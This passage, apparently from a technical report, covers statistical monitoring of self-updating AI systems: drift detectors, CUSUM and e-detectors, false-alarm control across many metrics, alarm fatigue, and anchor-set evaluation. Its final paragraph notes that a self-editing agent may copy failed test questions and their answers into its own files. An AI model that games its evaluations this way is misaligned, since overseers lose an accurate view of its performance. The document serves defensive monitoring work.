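This can bring false alarms back under control, but it can't restore the lost information. The model predicts part of any lasting loss as ordinary persistence, so only the rest appears in the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, each reading carries only a third as much information about a lasting shift as an independent reading would. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) extends the lower bound on delay to correlated data, provided that the information per reading converges to a constant. By that bound, the best possible delay is about three times as long. Testing more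 often also helps less than it appears to, because two scores from the same day usually share more noise than two scores from different months.

### Readings that are not normal

A success rate near 90% does not exactly follow a normal distribution, because it has more room to fall than to rise, but with 500 tasks the effect is modest. Under a normal approximation, a healthy system would fall below a floor of 86% about once in 14 years, compared with about once in 11 years under an exact calculation.

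The problem is much worse with small samples, such as the 25 weekly tasks of a single question type, where the limit was 18 correct answers. A healthy system will score that low about one week in 105, rather than the one in 740 expected from the normal curve. Charts that average many readings are less affected, because an average of independent readings is usually closer to normally distributed than the readings themselves.

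Zwetsloot and colleagues advise setting the limits from the actual distribution of the readings when it is clearly not normal. They are wary of transforming the data to make them look normal, since this can hide informative outliers. For 25 tasks, the operators can work out the exact probabilities and lower the limit to 17 correct answers. A healthy system would score that low about one week in 440. The lower limit makes real losses harder to catch. If the success rate on that type of question fell to 70%, the chance of an alert in a given week would be about one in two, compared with two in three under the previous limit.

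## How drift detectors perform on gradual change

Machine-learning researchers have developed their own counterparts to control charts, called *drift detectors*. Most monitor a *classifier*, a model that sorts records into categories, as it processes a continuous stream of data. Operators usually use them to decide when to retrain the model. Detectors differ mainly in what they measure, which determines how many *labels* (correct answers) they need and which declines in performance they miss.

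### Errors, windows and inputs

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published by João Gama and colleagues in 2004, tracks the classifier's error rate p over all records so far, along with its standard error s. It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and gives an alert when

p + s > p_min + 3 s_min.

Suppose the 500-task system is healthy for a year and then starts losing 0.2 points a week. If every week comes out as expected, it has lost 3.2 points after 16 weeks of decline, but the overall error rate that DDM tracks has risen by only 0.4 points, because most of the tasks it averages over are from the healthy year. That rise is just enough to trigger an alert, because an average over 34,000 tasks is very precise.

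Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, adds up how far each error exceeds the average error so far, less a small allowance, and raises an alert when the sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. The average it uses as a reference rises as the system degrades, but in a steady decline it never rises more than half as far as the error itself. Both methods normally restart after an alert, so if nobody repairs the system, the degraded level becomes the new reference.

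ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent readings and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it gives an alert and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. This lets it catch slow declines that short fixed windows miss. If a system loses r points a week and the weekly noise is σ, the two halves of a window of W weeks differ by rW/2 on average, with a standard error of 2σ/√W. The difference reaches three standard errors when

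W = (12σ/r)^(2/3).

For the 500-task system, that is 19 weeks at a loss of 0.2 points a week and about 86 weeks at 0.02. After a long healthy period, the faster decline would show in about 11 weeks, because the older part of the window would contain no loss. ADWIN's actual rule is stricter than three standard errors because it has to allow for the many cuts it tries. ADWIN also discards the older data after each alert, so the operators need a separate record of the system's total loss.

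Other detectors compare recent inputs with a reference sample, using a statistical test or a measure of distance. They need no labels, so they suit cases where correct answers are slow or expensive to get. But as Bayram and colleagues point out, a change in the inputs does not always affect performance, so these detectors can raise alarms when performance has not changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which one category falls from 70% of records to 30% and the classifier works as well as before, because it separates the categories cleanly.

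The opposite failure matters more for self-updating systems. An update can damage the system while users keep asking the same kinds of questions, and a detector that monitors only inputs will miss the damage.

| Method | Labels needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| DDM, Page-Hinkley | correct answers soon after the predictions | losses in anything except accuracy, and errors that the labels share |
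| ADWIN on the error rate | the same | the same, plus the total loss over several alerts |
| Comparison of inputs | none | a change in which answers are correct, and damage from the system's own updates |

### Two benchmarks from 2026

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity prices, weather records and gas-sensor readings. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, such as relabelling every record in one category or rearranging the input columns. In the gradual version, the share of altered records rose steadily from zero to 100% over 500 to 2,500 records. They ran each combination 50 times, with a classifier that kept learning from every record.

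An alarm counted as correct if it came after the change began and before a cutoff, which was set 500 to 2,500 records after the change was complete. *Recall* is meant to be the share of drifts that a detector catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. The table averages the published figures over four kinds of change. SEED and STEPD compare recent results with older ones, RDDM is a variant of DDM, and GMA is a moving-average chart.

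| Detector | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 54% | 48% | 20% |
| STEPD | 56% | 46% | 21% |
| ADWIN | 48% | 24% | 6% |
| DDM | 19% | 81% | 6% |
| RDDM | 26% | 100% | 7% |
| GMA | 99% | 100% | 7% |
| Page-Hinkley | 3% | 5% | 6% |

The perfect recall of RDDM and GMA means very little. In the gradual version, the period in which an alarm counted as correct covered about 11% of the average stream, so a detector that fired at random moments would have a precision of about 11%. These two did no better. Recall is also inflated for detectors that fire often, because several alarms for the same drift count as several successes.

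SEED and STEPD had the best balance overall, but even so, about four in five of their alarms about gradual drift were false. A detector that monitored only the inputs caught 96% of the abrupt column rearrangements and 76% of the gradual ones. It caught none of the relabellings, which left the inputs unchanged.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors on 16 real and synthetic datasets, with nine configurations of a simple classifier. They left every detector at its default settings. Their overall score is

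share of drifts caught × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − delay / longest allowed delay).

A detector scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it catches 80% of drifts, a quarter of its alarms are false, and its average delay is 30% of the limit. Repeated alarms for the same drift don't affect the score.

The detectors generally scored worse on gradual drift, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms, as were SEED and RDDM. Page-Hinkley and DDM gave few false alarms but were slow.

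The gradual drift in these benchmarks is fast compared with the losses that concern operators of self-updating systems. At 500 graded tasks a week, a transition of 2,500 records would take five weeks, and by the end every record would follow the new pattern. Cerqueira and colleagues left out drift in which a single pattern changes continuously, although that kind is closer to slow degradation. In both benchmarks the drift came from the data, so neither tests a system that damages itself.

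### Why the rankings change

DDM raises few alarms in one benchmark and many in the other, probably in part because Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector. For each dataset, they used the settings that scored best on the other six. Tuning improved most detectors, though not SEED, and Cerqueira and colleagues credit it with much of STEPD's success. Testing with default settings shows what an operator would get without tuning, but it can underrate a good method.

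The classifier matters too, because an error-rate detector monitors only the classifier's mistakes. Iovine and colleagues ran three detectors on the same synthetic stream of gradual drift with three classifiers. The score here is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of drifts caught.

| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
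| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM ranked first with a Naive Bayes classifier but last with a Hoeffding tree, where the gap between its false alarms fell from about 238,000 records to 1,400. ADWIN missed no more drifts than CUSUM and responded faster with all three classifiers, but it gave false alarms far more often, so it had the lowest score with two of them.

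In the other benchmark, Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that Page-Hinkley has fundamental limitations because it did badly with both default and tuned settings. But in their test of relabelling on the electricity data, its score for balancing precision and recall rose from 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree to 0.78 with another classifier, close to the best result in the table.

Rankings also depend on when an alarm counts as correct. Suppose a transition lasts 2,500 records and a detector fires 3,000 records after the transition starts. Cerqueira and colleagues would count this as a success, because their deadline runs from the end of the transition. The same alarm would be false under a rule that allows 2,500 records from the start. The longer allowance probably explains an odd result in their tests on synthetic streams, where nearly every detector scored higher on gradual drift than on abrupt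 drift.

An earlier comparison, *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), had a similar problem. It found that ADWIN detected abrupt drift in synthetic data perfectly, but when the transition took 10,000 records or more, the false-positive rate of the error-rate detectors rose as high as 100%. The length of a transition shouldn't affect the data before it, so some of these false alarms may have been early detections of a change that had already begun.

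### The cost of a wrong statistical model

A CUSUM accumulates noise if it weighs the evidence using a wrong model of the data. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much this impairs detection when a language model starts making things up mid-answer. The detectors read 33 measurements per token, and their settings allowed a false alarm every 100 tokens on average, except for the simplest model's.

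| Detector | Average delay in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM that assumes independent bell curves | about 41 | not given |
| Linear score for each token, no accumulation | 31 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token, no accumulation | 18 | 40% |
| Neural network that learns from the sequence | 13 | 30% |
| The same network with a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The bell-curve CUSUM was slower than a simple score with no memory. Itkin attributes this to the false assumption that the 33 measurements follow independent bell curves. Moving from the linear score to the learned CUSUM saved 19 tokens, about 13 from scoring each token better and only 4.5 from accumulating evidence.

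These delays count only the onsets that a detector caught, so a detector that catches only easy cases looks better than it should. The learned CUSUM was the fastest, but it also caught the smallest share of onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm limit of one per 100 tokens was also loose. Answers averaged about 120 tokens, so the limit allowed roughly one false alarm per correct answer.

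A hallucination starts abruptly, so these delays don't apply to gradual drift, but the underlying problem does. Operators who chart a complicated set of measurements may gain more from finding a better way to score those measurements than from using a better chart.

### Testing for harmful change

Many drift detectors offer no way to set the false-alarm rate in advance. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) tuned a rival detector to give a false alarm every 600 records on one dataset, and the same settings gave one every 285 records on another. Their own EWMA detector controlled false alarms by adjusting its limit to the classifier's estimated error rate, but they designed it mainly for abrupt change.

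*Anytime-valid* methods have an error guarantee that holds however often the operators look at the data. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid only if it is calculated once, on a sample whose size was chosen in advance. Someone who recalculates it after every record and stops at the first alarming result will be wrong far more than 5% of the time. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each moment, with at least a 95% chance that all of them are correct.

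Podkopaev and Ramdas use this idea to test for harmful change in a deployed model. The operators choose a loss to monitor, such as the error rate, and a tolerance for how much worse it may get. They then

1. calculate an upper bound U on the model's average loss before release, from a labelled sample;
2. update a lower bound L on its average loss since release, as labels arrive;
3. give an alert when L > U + tolerance.

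If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%. The method needs true labels, though they can arrive late or for only some records. It assumes that the data are independent and that the loss has a maximum, but little else. In one experiment, the researchers distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 points. Of these distortions, only shifting the digits within the image consistently caused an alert, although it looks like the mildest to a person.

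The guarantee still holds if the data drift slowly, as long as the operators use a bound suited to changing averages. But the test then applies to the average loss since release, which hides a recent decline. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the 500-task system loses 0.2 points a week from the day of release. Its current loss reaches 5 points in week 25, but its average loss does not reach 5 points until week 49. If the system first runs for a year without loss, the average reaches 5 points 81 weeks after the decline starts, when the current loss is 16 points. The margins of error in L and U add to these delays.

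The remedy is to start a new test at every check and raise an alert as soon as any test does. Data from the healthy year don't dilute the evidence in a recently started test. The guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will eventually happen, but the average time to the first one is at least 1/δ checks, where δ is the error rate of each test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another method, whose expected delay is shorter when the harm is larger.

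### Betting that the system has declined

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes change detectors based on imaginary bets. Each week the operators add one dollar to a pot and bet the whole pot that the system has got worse. They set the odds so that they can't expect to profit while the system is healthy, which makes a large pot evidence of decline.

Suppose the 500-task system fails on at most 10% of tasks when healthy, and the operators bet that it now fails on 12%. Each failure multiplies the pot by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and each success multiplies it by 0.88/0.90 ≈ 0.978. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

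0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 0.978 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the bet loses money on average. Multiplying over a week's 500 tasks gives that week's factor, L, and the pot follows the rule

M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1).

| Week | Failures out of 500 | Factor | Pot after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 58 | 1.90 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 61 | 3.51 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 57 | 1.55 | 23 |
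| 5 | 66 | 9.78 | 235 |
| 6 | 63 | 5.29 | 1,249 |

If the operators want an average of at least 465 weeks between false alarms, they set the limit at $465, and the alert comes in week 6. A Shewhart chart would not have raised an alert, because it needed more than 70 failures in a single week and no week had that many.

The proof of the guarantee is short. While the system is healthy, the bets are fair or worse, so the pot can't on average exceed the money that has gone in, which is one dollar a week. At the first false alarm the pot holds at least $465. The average number of weeks before that alarm must therefore be at least 465. An *e-detector* is any running quantity M with this property, which in symbols is

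E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ that decides when to stop, as long as nothing has changed.

Shin and colleagues tried the method on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They looked for a rise in the average points difference from −1 or below to above +1, assuming only that no game would end with a gap of more than 80 points. The detector was set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it signalled a change in early 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team.

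The guarantee holds only while the failure rate, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or below 10%. The readings don't have to be independent, and the rate can vary below that ceiling. If a difficult topic pushes a healthy system to 11% for a month, the bets become favourable and the guarantee no longer holds. The operators could raise the ceiling to 11%, but they would then have no protection against a real rise from 10% to 11%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the healthy behaviour is also unknown.

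### The price in delay

The basic guarantee delays detection only slightly. For the betting argument to guarantee an average of 465 checks between false alarms, the operators have to raise the CUSUM's limit from the usual 5 to ln(465), or about 6.1. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum grows by 0.5 per check on average, so the higher limit adds about two checks to a delay of ten. In the 500-task example, with a loss of 0.2 points a week and every week's result exactly as expected, the pot passes $465 in week 11, compared with about 10 weeks for the EWMA.

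Detection takes longer when operators don't know the size of the loss. They can average several e-detectors, say ten, each tuned to a different failure rate, because the average is also an e-detector. Each one then has a tenth of the weight, so the best of the ten has to grow ten times as large to trigger an alert as it would alone. For a shift of one standard deviation, this adds at most about five checks to the delay.

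A promise that there will probably *never* be a false alarm makes detection much slower. With the limit at $20, keeping the chance of ever having a false alarm below 5% means the operators can put in no more than one dollar over the system's whole life. They might put in 1/(t(t + 1)) dollars in week t, which adds up to one dollar over time. If the system declines after week 100, the newest stake is about a hundredth of a cent and has to grow 200,000-fold, compared with 465-fold under the weaker guarantee. That takes about twice as long, and the delay increases the longer the system stays healthy before declining.

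For gradual drift, the proofs cover only false alarms. Shin and colleagues' limits on detection delay assume that the system moves to a new level and then stays statistically the same. The 11 weeks above is therefore an estimate for one rate of decline rather than a guarantee.

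## How false alarms use up overseers' attention

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one metric can produce more alerts than people have time to investigate when a team monitors hundreds of metrics. Suppose the operators of an AI system check 200 metrics every day, and each has a 1% chance of a false alert. On average they will get

200 × 0.01 = 2

false alerts a day. If a real problem begins every 90 days, that makes 180 false alerts for each real problem. At half an hour per alert, the operators would spend 90 hours on false alerts for every problem they found.

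### What an alert should make the operators believe

If each problem triggers one alert, only one alert in 181, or about 0.6%, is real. An operator who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every problem.

An alert about a small loss is weak evidence even when something is definitely wrong. Suppose one of the 200 metrics has worsened by half a standard deviation of its daily noise, and the operators don't know which. It now has a 3.4% chance of triggering an alert each day, compared with 1% for each of the others. When a metric triggers an alert, the chance that it is the one that worsened rises only from 0.5% to 1.7%.

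Waiting for an alert to repeat helps detect large losses but not small ones. In a healthy system, one of the 200 metrics will trigger alerts on three consecutive days about once every 14 years, so a run of three is strong evidence of a real loss. But the metric that has fallen by half a standard deviation would take about 70 years on average to produce such a run.

These figures are for metrics that vary independently. If the metrics are correlated, false alerts still average two a day but arrive in bursts. Suppose the 200 metrics form 20 groups of ten, and the metrics in each group always move together. False alerts then come ten at a time, about every five days, and 82% of days have none, compared with 13% if the metrics were independent.

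In the grouped system, a burst of ten alerts is no better evidence of a problem than a single alert. If the metrics were independent, a burst would be strong evidence, because ten or more false alerts would coincide less than once in 60 years. Operators of the grouped system who recognise each burst as one event have only 18 false events to investigate for each real problem. Real metrics are usually only partly correlated, so their pattern of alerts falls somewhere between these two cases.

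### Five detectors on data that did not change

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by running five common drift detectors on census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors received a random batch of records from the same dataset, so any alarm was false. Singh then shifted the recorded ages by 5 to 20 years, spreading the change over ten days, and counted the share of those days with an alarm. The table shows averages over five repetitions, and the last two columns use batches of 200 records.

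| Detector | What it measures | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Days with an alarm, 5-year shift | Days with an alarm, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | difference between two histograms | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) | largest gap between two cumulative distributions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
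| Least-squares density difference (LSDD) | difference between two estimated densities | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | distance between two sets of whole records | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | how well a classifier can tell new records from old | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

With batches of 50 records, PSI gave a false alarm every day. Singh used ten bins per histogram and the standard industry limit of 0.2. At that batch size, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for each feature, so at least one of the 14 features will almost always exceed the limit. With 200 records, the average falls to about 0.045. An alert limit copied from another team can therefore be useless if the two teams use different sample sizes.

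MMD had the fewest false alarms at batches of 200 but missed every shift. KS had the best balance, and Singh recommends it as a default. The test favoured KS, though, because KS examines each feature separately and only one feature changed. The shifts were also fast, like those in the two 2026 benchmarks.

Singh also tried a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With 14 features, an error rate of 5% becomes 0.36% per feature, although the paper gives 0.7%. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms and made the detectors less sensitive, but the detailed results support neither claim. The false-alarm counts for KS, LSDD and MMD are identical with and without the correction at all ten batch sizes, and the paper gives no detection results for the corrected versions.

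The uncorrected KS counts are also surprisingly low. Fourteen independent tests at 5% would give a false alarm on about half of all days, but Singh found one on about 1% of days. This may be because the software applied a correction in both versions.

### What a correction costs

In the 200-metric example, the operators would need an error rate of 0.005% per metric to have a 1% chance of any false alert on a given day. The table shows how this affects the average delay before an alert when one metric suddenly gets worse by one standard deviation. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

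| Rule for each metric | False alerts from all 200 metrics | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each reading alone, 1% error rate | 2 a day | 11 days |
| Judge each reading alone, 0.005% error rate | 1 every 100 days | 520 days |
| CUSUM with a false alarm every 100 days | 2 a day | 6 days |
| CUSUM with a false alarm every 20,000 days | 1 every 100 days | 16 days |

The correction cuts false alerts by a factor of 200 in both cases. It makes detection almost fifty times slower with single readings, but adds only ten days with a CUSUM. Operators who monitor many metrics therefore have an especially strong reason to accumulate evidence. With the corrected CUSUM, they would get about one false alert for each real one.

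### A clinical monitor with three alarm limits

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested how a CUSUM's limit affects false alarms and detection. They simulated a medical model that predicts 16 conditions, and ran each simulation with the same three random seeds, for 48 runs in all. The monitor tracked the gap in error rates between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

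Each check covered 1,200 simulated patients. The first eight checks set the reference, and the next twelve tested for false alarms. The simulation then made the model miss more of the sick patients in the disadvantaged group. The limit was 4, 6 or 8 times the standard deviation of the healthy readings, with a fixed minimum.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Healthy checks per false alarm |
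|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 checks | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 checks | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 checks | 11 | 3 | 52 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 8 prevented 48 false alarms, but three more changes went undetected. It also delayed detection by an average of 1.4 checks, during which the damaged model scored about 1,700 more patients. Roy and colleagues point out that this average understates the harm because it leaves out missed changes.

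They warn against treating zero false alarms as the goal. In a smaller test of six runs, raising the limit from 4 to 8 cut false alarms from six to none, and the monitor caught four of the six changes at every setting. But the average delay in catching them rose from 1.25 checks to 5.25, or from 1,500 patients to 6,300. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the rate is zero, because the six runs contained only 72 healthy checks. At the false alarm rate in the larger test, about one in four sets of 72 checks would have none by chance.

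The average number of checks between false alarms describes very few of the runs. At the middle limit, 43 of the 48 runs had no false alarms, while the other five averaged more than five each within twelve checks. Those five runs all used the same random seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from runs with one other seed. The 48 runs therefore provide much less independent evidence than 48 unrelated runs would.

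Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population may not work on another. Much of the problem probably comes from errors in the reference, because a CUSUM accumulates them. The monitor's allowance was only 0.005 per check, while the reference, an average of eight readings, had a standard error of about 0.018. A longer healthy period or a larger allowance would make the monitor less vulnerable to these errors.

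### How people respond to unreliable alarms

False alarms also change how people treat later alarms, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. Most of the field evidence comes from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded 2.56 million alarms from 461 intensive care patients in 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

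Even a correct alarm may need no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. Drift alerts can have the same problem when a metric has really changed but no one is worse off. On a children's ward, only 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) called for action, according to *Study*, a report by Becker's Hospital Review. This is close to the share of real alerts in the 200-metric example.

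Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm, and counted how many of that patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, it rose from 7.7 minutes to 15.6.

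The ward's raw figures suggest that as alarms accumulated, nurses answered many as promptly as before but left others for about an hour. The median response took 9.8 minutes after few alarms and 8.3 after many, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 18 minutes in the first case and 58 in the second. The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, so alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation. Some nurses may also have correctly judged that a particular patient's alarms were harmless.

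Laboratory experiments can vary the reliability of alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of alarms were true, for example, they would respond to about a quarter of all alarms. This is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones, because they ignore many true alarms and still respond to many false ones.

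Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that many people ignore nearly all alarms when the alarms are often false. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. The alarm system was equally sensitive in every group, but the researchers varied how often faults occurred, so the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When only 10% were true, students eventually responded to about 16% of alarms. Of the 35 students in groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

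Ignoring alarms was often the sensible choice in that experiment, because a wrong response was penalized as much as a missed fault and students could not check whether an alarm was true. In a second experiment, 80 students could check alarms against reliable data, and each check took about eight seconds. In the group where 90% of alarms were false, students checked almost all of them and made the right decision about 98% of the time. Students in the group where 90% were true more often responded without checking. Checking took time from their other work. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students completed an average of 61 arithmetic tasks, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

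People still rarely ignored alerts in a third experiment, where each check took about 14 seconds, but in a fourth, extra work affected how they responded. Operators may therefore be willing to investigate unreliable alerts if they have a way to check them and enough time. But the experiments lasted about an hour at most, too short to show how people would behave after months of false alarms.

Unreliable warnings can also fail to help people who don't deliberately ignore them. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes a laboratory test in which an early warning sound helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In a second test, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings didn't help. The two tests also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

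### From neglected alarms to harm

Bonafide and colleagues measured delay but not injury, and too few of their alarms required a rescue for them to study outcomes. Other sources report harm. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths in a US government database over four years. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, also keeps its own database. ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, counts 98 alarm-related events in that database between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal.

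These totals also cover other alarm problems, such as wrongly set alarms, and they are incomplete because hospitals don't report every event. A few cases are linked more specifically to alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died after several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff remembered hearing, and US officials concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

There is good evidence that people often neglect unreliable alarms and that this neglect has sometimes contributed to deaths. These studies don't establish how much harm a given number of false alarms causes, so operators can't use them to decide where to set a limit.

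None of them involved people overseeing AI systems either. The retailer chose a less sensitive monitor to keep its alerts manageable, which shows that review capacity can limit detection. It doesn't show whether the retailer's reviewers had begun to ignore alerts. Drift alerts also differ from hospital alarms in ways that could make people either more or less likely to ignore them. Operators rarely have to respond within minutes, so they have time to check, but a proper check may take hours.

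### Limiting the share of alerts that are false

One way to protect operators' attention is to control the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of reported changes that are false. If a method flags N metrics, of which V have not changed, then

FDR = E[V / max(N, 1)].

An FDR of 10% would mean that, on average, nine in ten flagged metrics had really changed. This is much better than one in 181, but continuous monitoring can't guarantee that rate indefinitely.

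Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a method with a finite average run length (ARL) can't guarantee a false detection rate (FDR) below 100%. If nothing ever changes, such a method still eventually gives an alarm. Everything it flags at that moment is false, so the FDR is 100% for anyone who acts on the first alert. Making false alarms rarer delays that alert but doesn't lower the FDR.

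One solution is to let the permitted false discovery rate (FDR) grow with the time spent monitoring. The method divides the FDR by the expected number of checks before someone acts on a report, and keeps this ratio below a chosen level α. If operators want an FDR of at most 10% at any time in the next 90 daily checks, they set α = 0.10/90. The guarantee then holds whether they act on the first alert or wait for several.

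The method gives each metric an e-detector, the imaginary pot of money that grows as evidence of a decline builds up. It ranks the K pots from largest to smallest, and flags the top r metrics if the rth pot is at least

K/(αr).

It uses the largest r for which this is true. With 200 metrics, a single metric needs a pot of $180,000 before the method flags it alone. If ten metrics are declining together, each needs only $18,000. This rule is called *e-d-BH*. A stricter version, *e-d-Bonferroni*, always requires $180,000. Both guarantees hold even when metrics are correlated, as long as each bet is fair to someone who can see all the metrics.

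Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested both rules on 100 simulated streams over 400 checks. In some runs nothing changed, and in others 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at check 101. They compared the rules with separate charts that did not adjust for the number of streams.

| Method | Chance of a false alert in 400 checks if nothing changes | Checks needed to flag 80% of 10 changed streams | Checks needed to flag 80% of 50 changed streams |
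|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |

Using e-d-BH reduced the chance of a false alert from 97% to 3%. It delayed detection by 24 checks when 10 streams changed and by 9 when 50 did. The changes were sudden, so these delays don't apply directly to gradual drift. If only one metric is declining, e-d-BH has no advantage over e-d-Bonferroni because it requires as much evidence.

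An FDR guarantee that applies only at a check chosen in advance gives much less protection. One older method in the same study kept the FDR below 5% at each fixed check, but when nothing had changed and operators acted on the first alert, 91% of runs produced a false report. Operators who buy or build such a monitor should therefore ask whether its guarantee holds at the time they will act on an alert. Like alpha-investing, which rations errors over a series of updates, these methods have to account for every check that could produce a false alarm.

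### Limiting the number of alerts

Controlling the FDR does not limit how many alerts the operators receive. If an update damages 40 metrics, an FDR of 10% allows about four false alerts on top of the 40 real ones. Operators who can investigate only ten alerts a month may prefer to limit the number of alerts directly.

Operators can limit either false alerts or all alerts. For 200 metrics to average one false alert every 30 days, each should average no more than one every 6,000 days. An e-detector achieves this if it alerts when its pot reaches $6,000 and the operators empty the pot after each alert. For a loss of one standard deviation, the rough delay formula gives about 17 days, compared with 24 for a threshold of $180,000. The 30-day limit applies only to false alerts, so the operators still hear about every metric that accumulates enough evidence.

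A strict cap on all alerts makes the workload predictable but doesn't guarantee that the alerts are useful. With a cap of ten a month, all ten could be false if the system is healthy. If 40 metrics are declining, the cap hides at least 30 of them. If the underlying rule produces 60 false alerts a month, as in the 200-metric example, operators who choose ten at random will read any given alert only about one time in six.

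Most teams would choose the most serious alerts instead, so the ranking matters. If they rank metrics by how far the latest reading is from normal, a slow decline will usually rank below a large random fluctuation each month. Ranking by accumulated evidence moves the declining metric up the list as its decline continues, while most healthy metrics stay near the bottom.

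## Which detection designs catch gradual loss at a bearable cost

A design for catching gradual loss involves five choices: data the system has not shaped, a reference, a way to accumulate evidence, a limit on alerts, and a plan for responding to them. One bad choice can undo good ones. For example, a CUSUM with a frozen reference will miss a decline if its weekly score comes from records the system has distorted.

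Trustworthy data are usually the most expensive part of a detection design. Operators can get them from an anchor set, an old version running alongside the new one, people the system doesn't affect, or audits that supply true answers.

### Anchor sets

Reusing an anchor set takes little expert time, because experts work out the answers once and every later version is tested on the same questions. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 a radiology exam and repeated the questions several months later. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would change its answers if asked twice on the same day.

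The main danger is that the anchor set leaks into the system. An agent that edits its own files may copy the questions it failed, and their answers, into those files. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a check in which a separate language model scores each proposed edit for copied test material and rejects edits that score too high.

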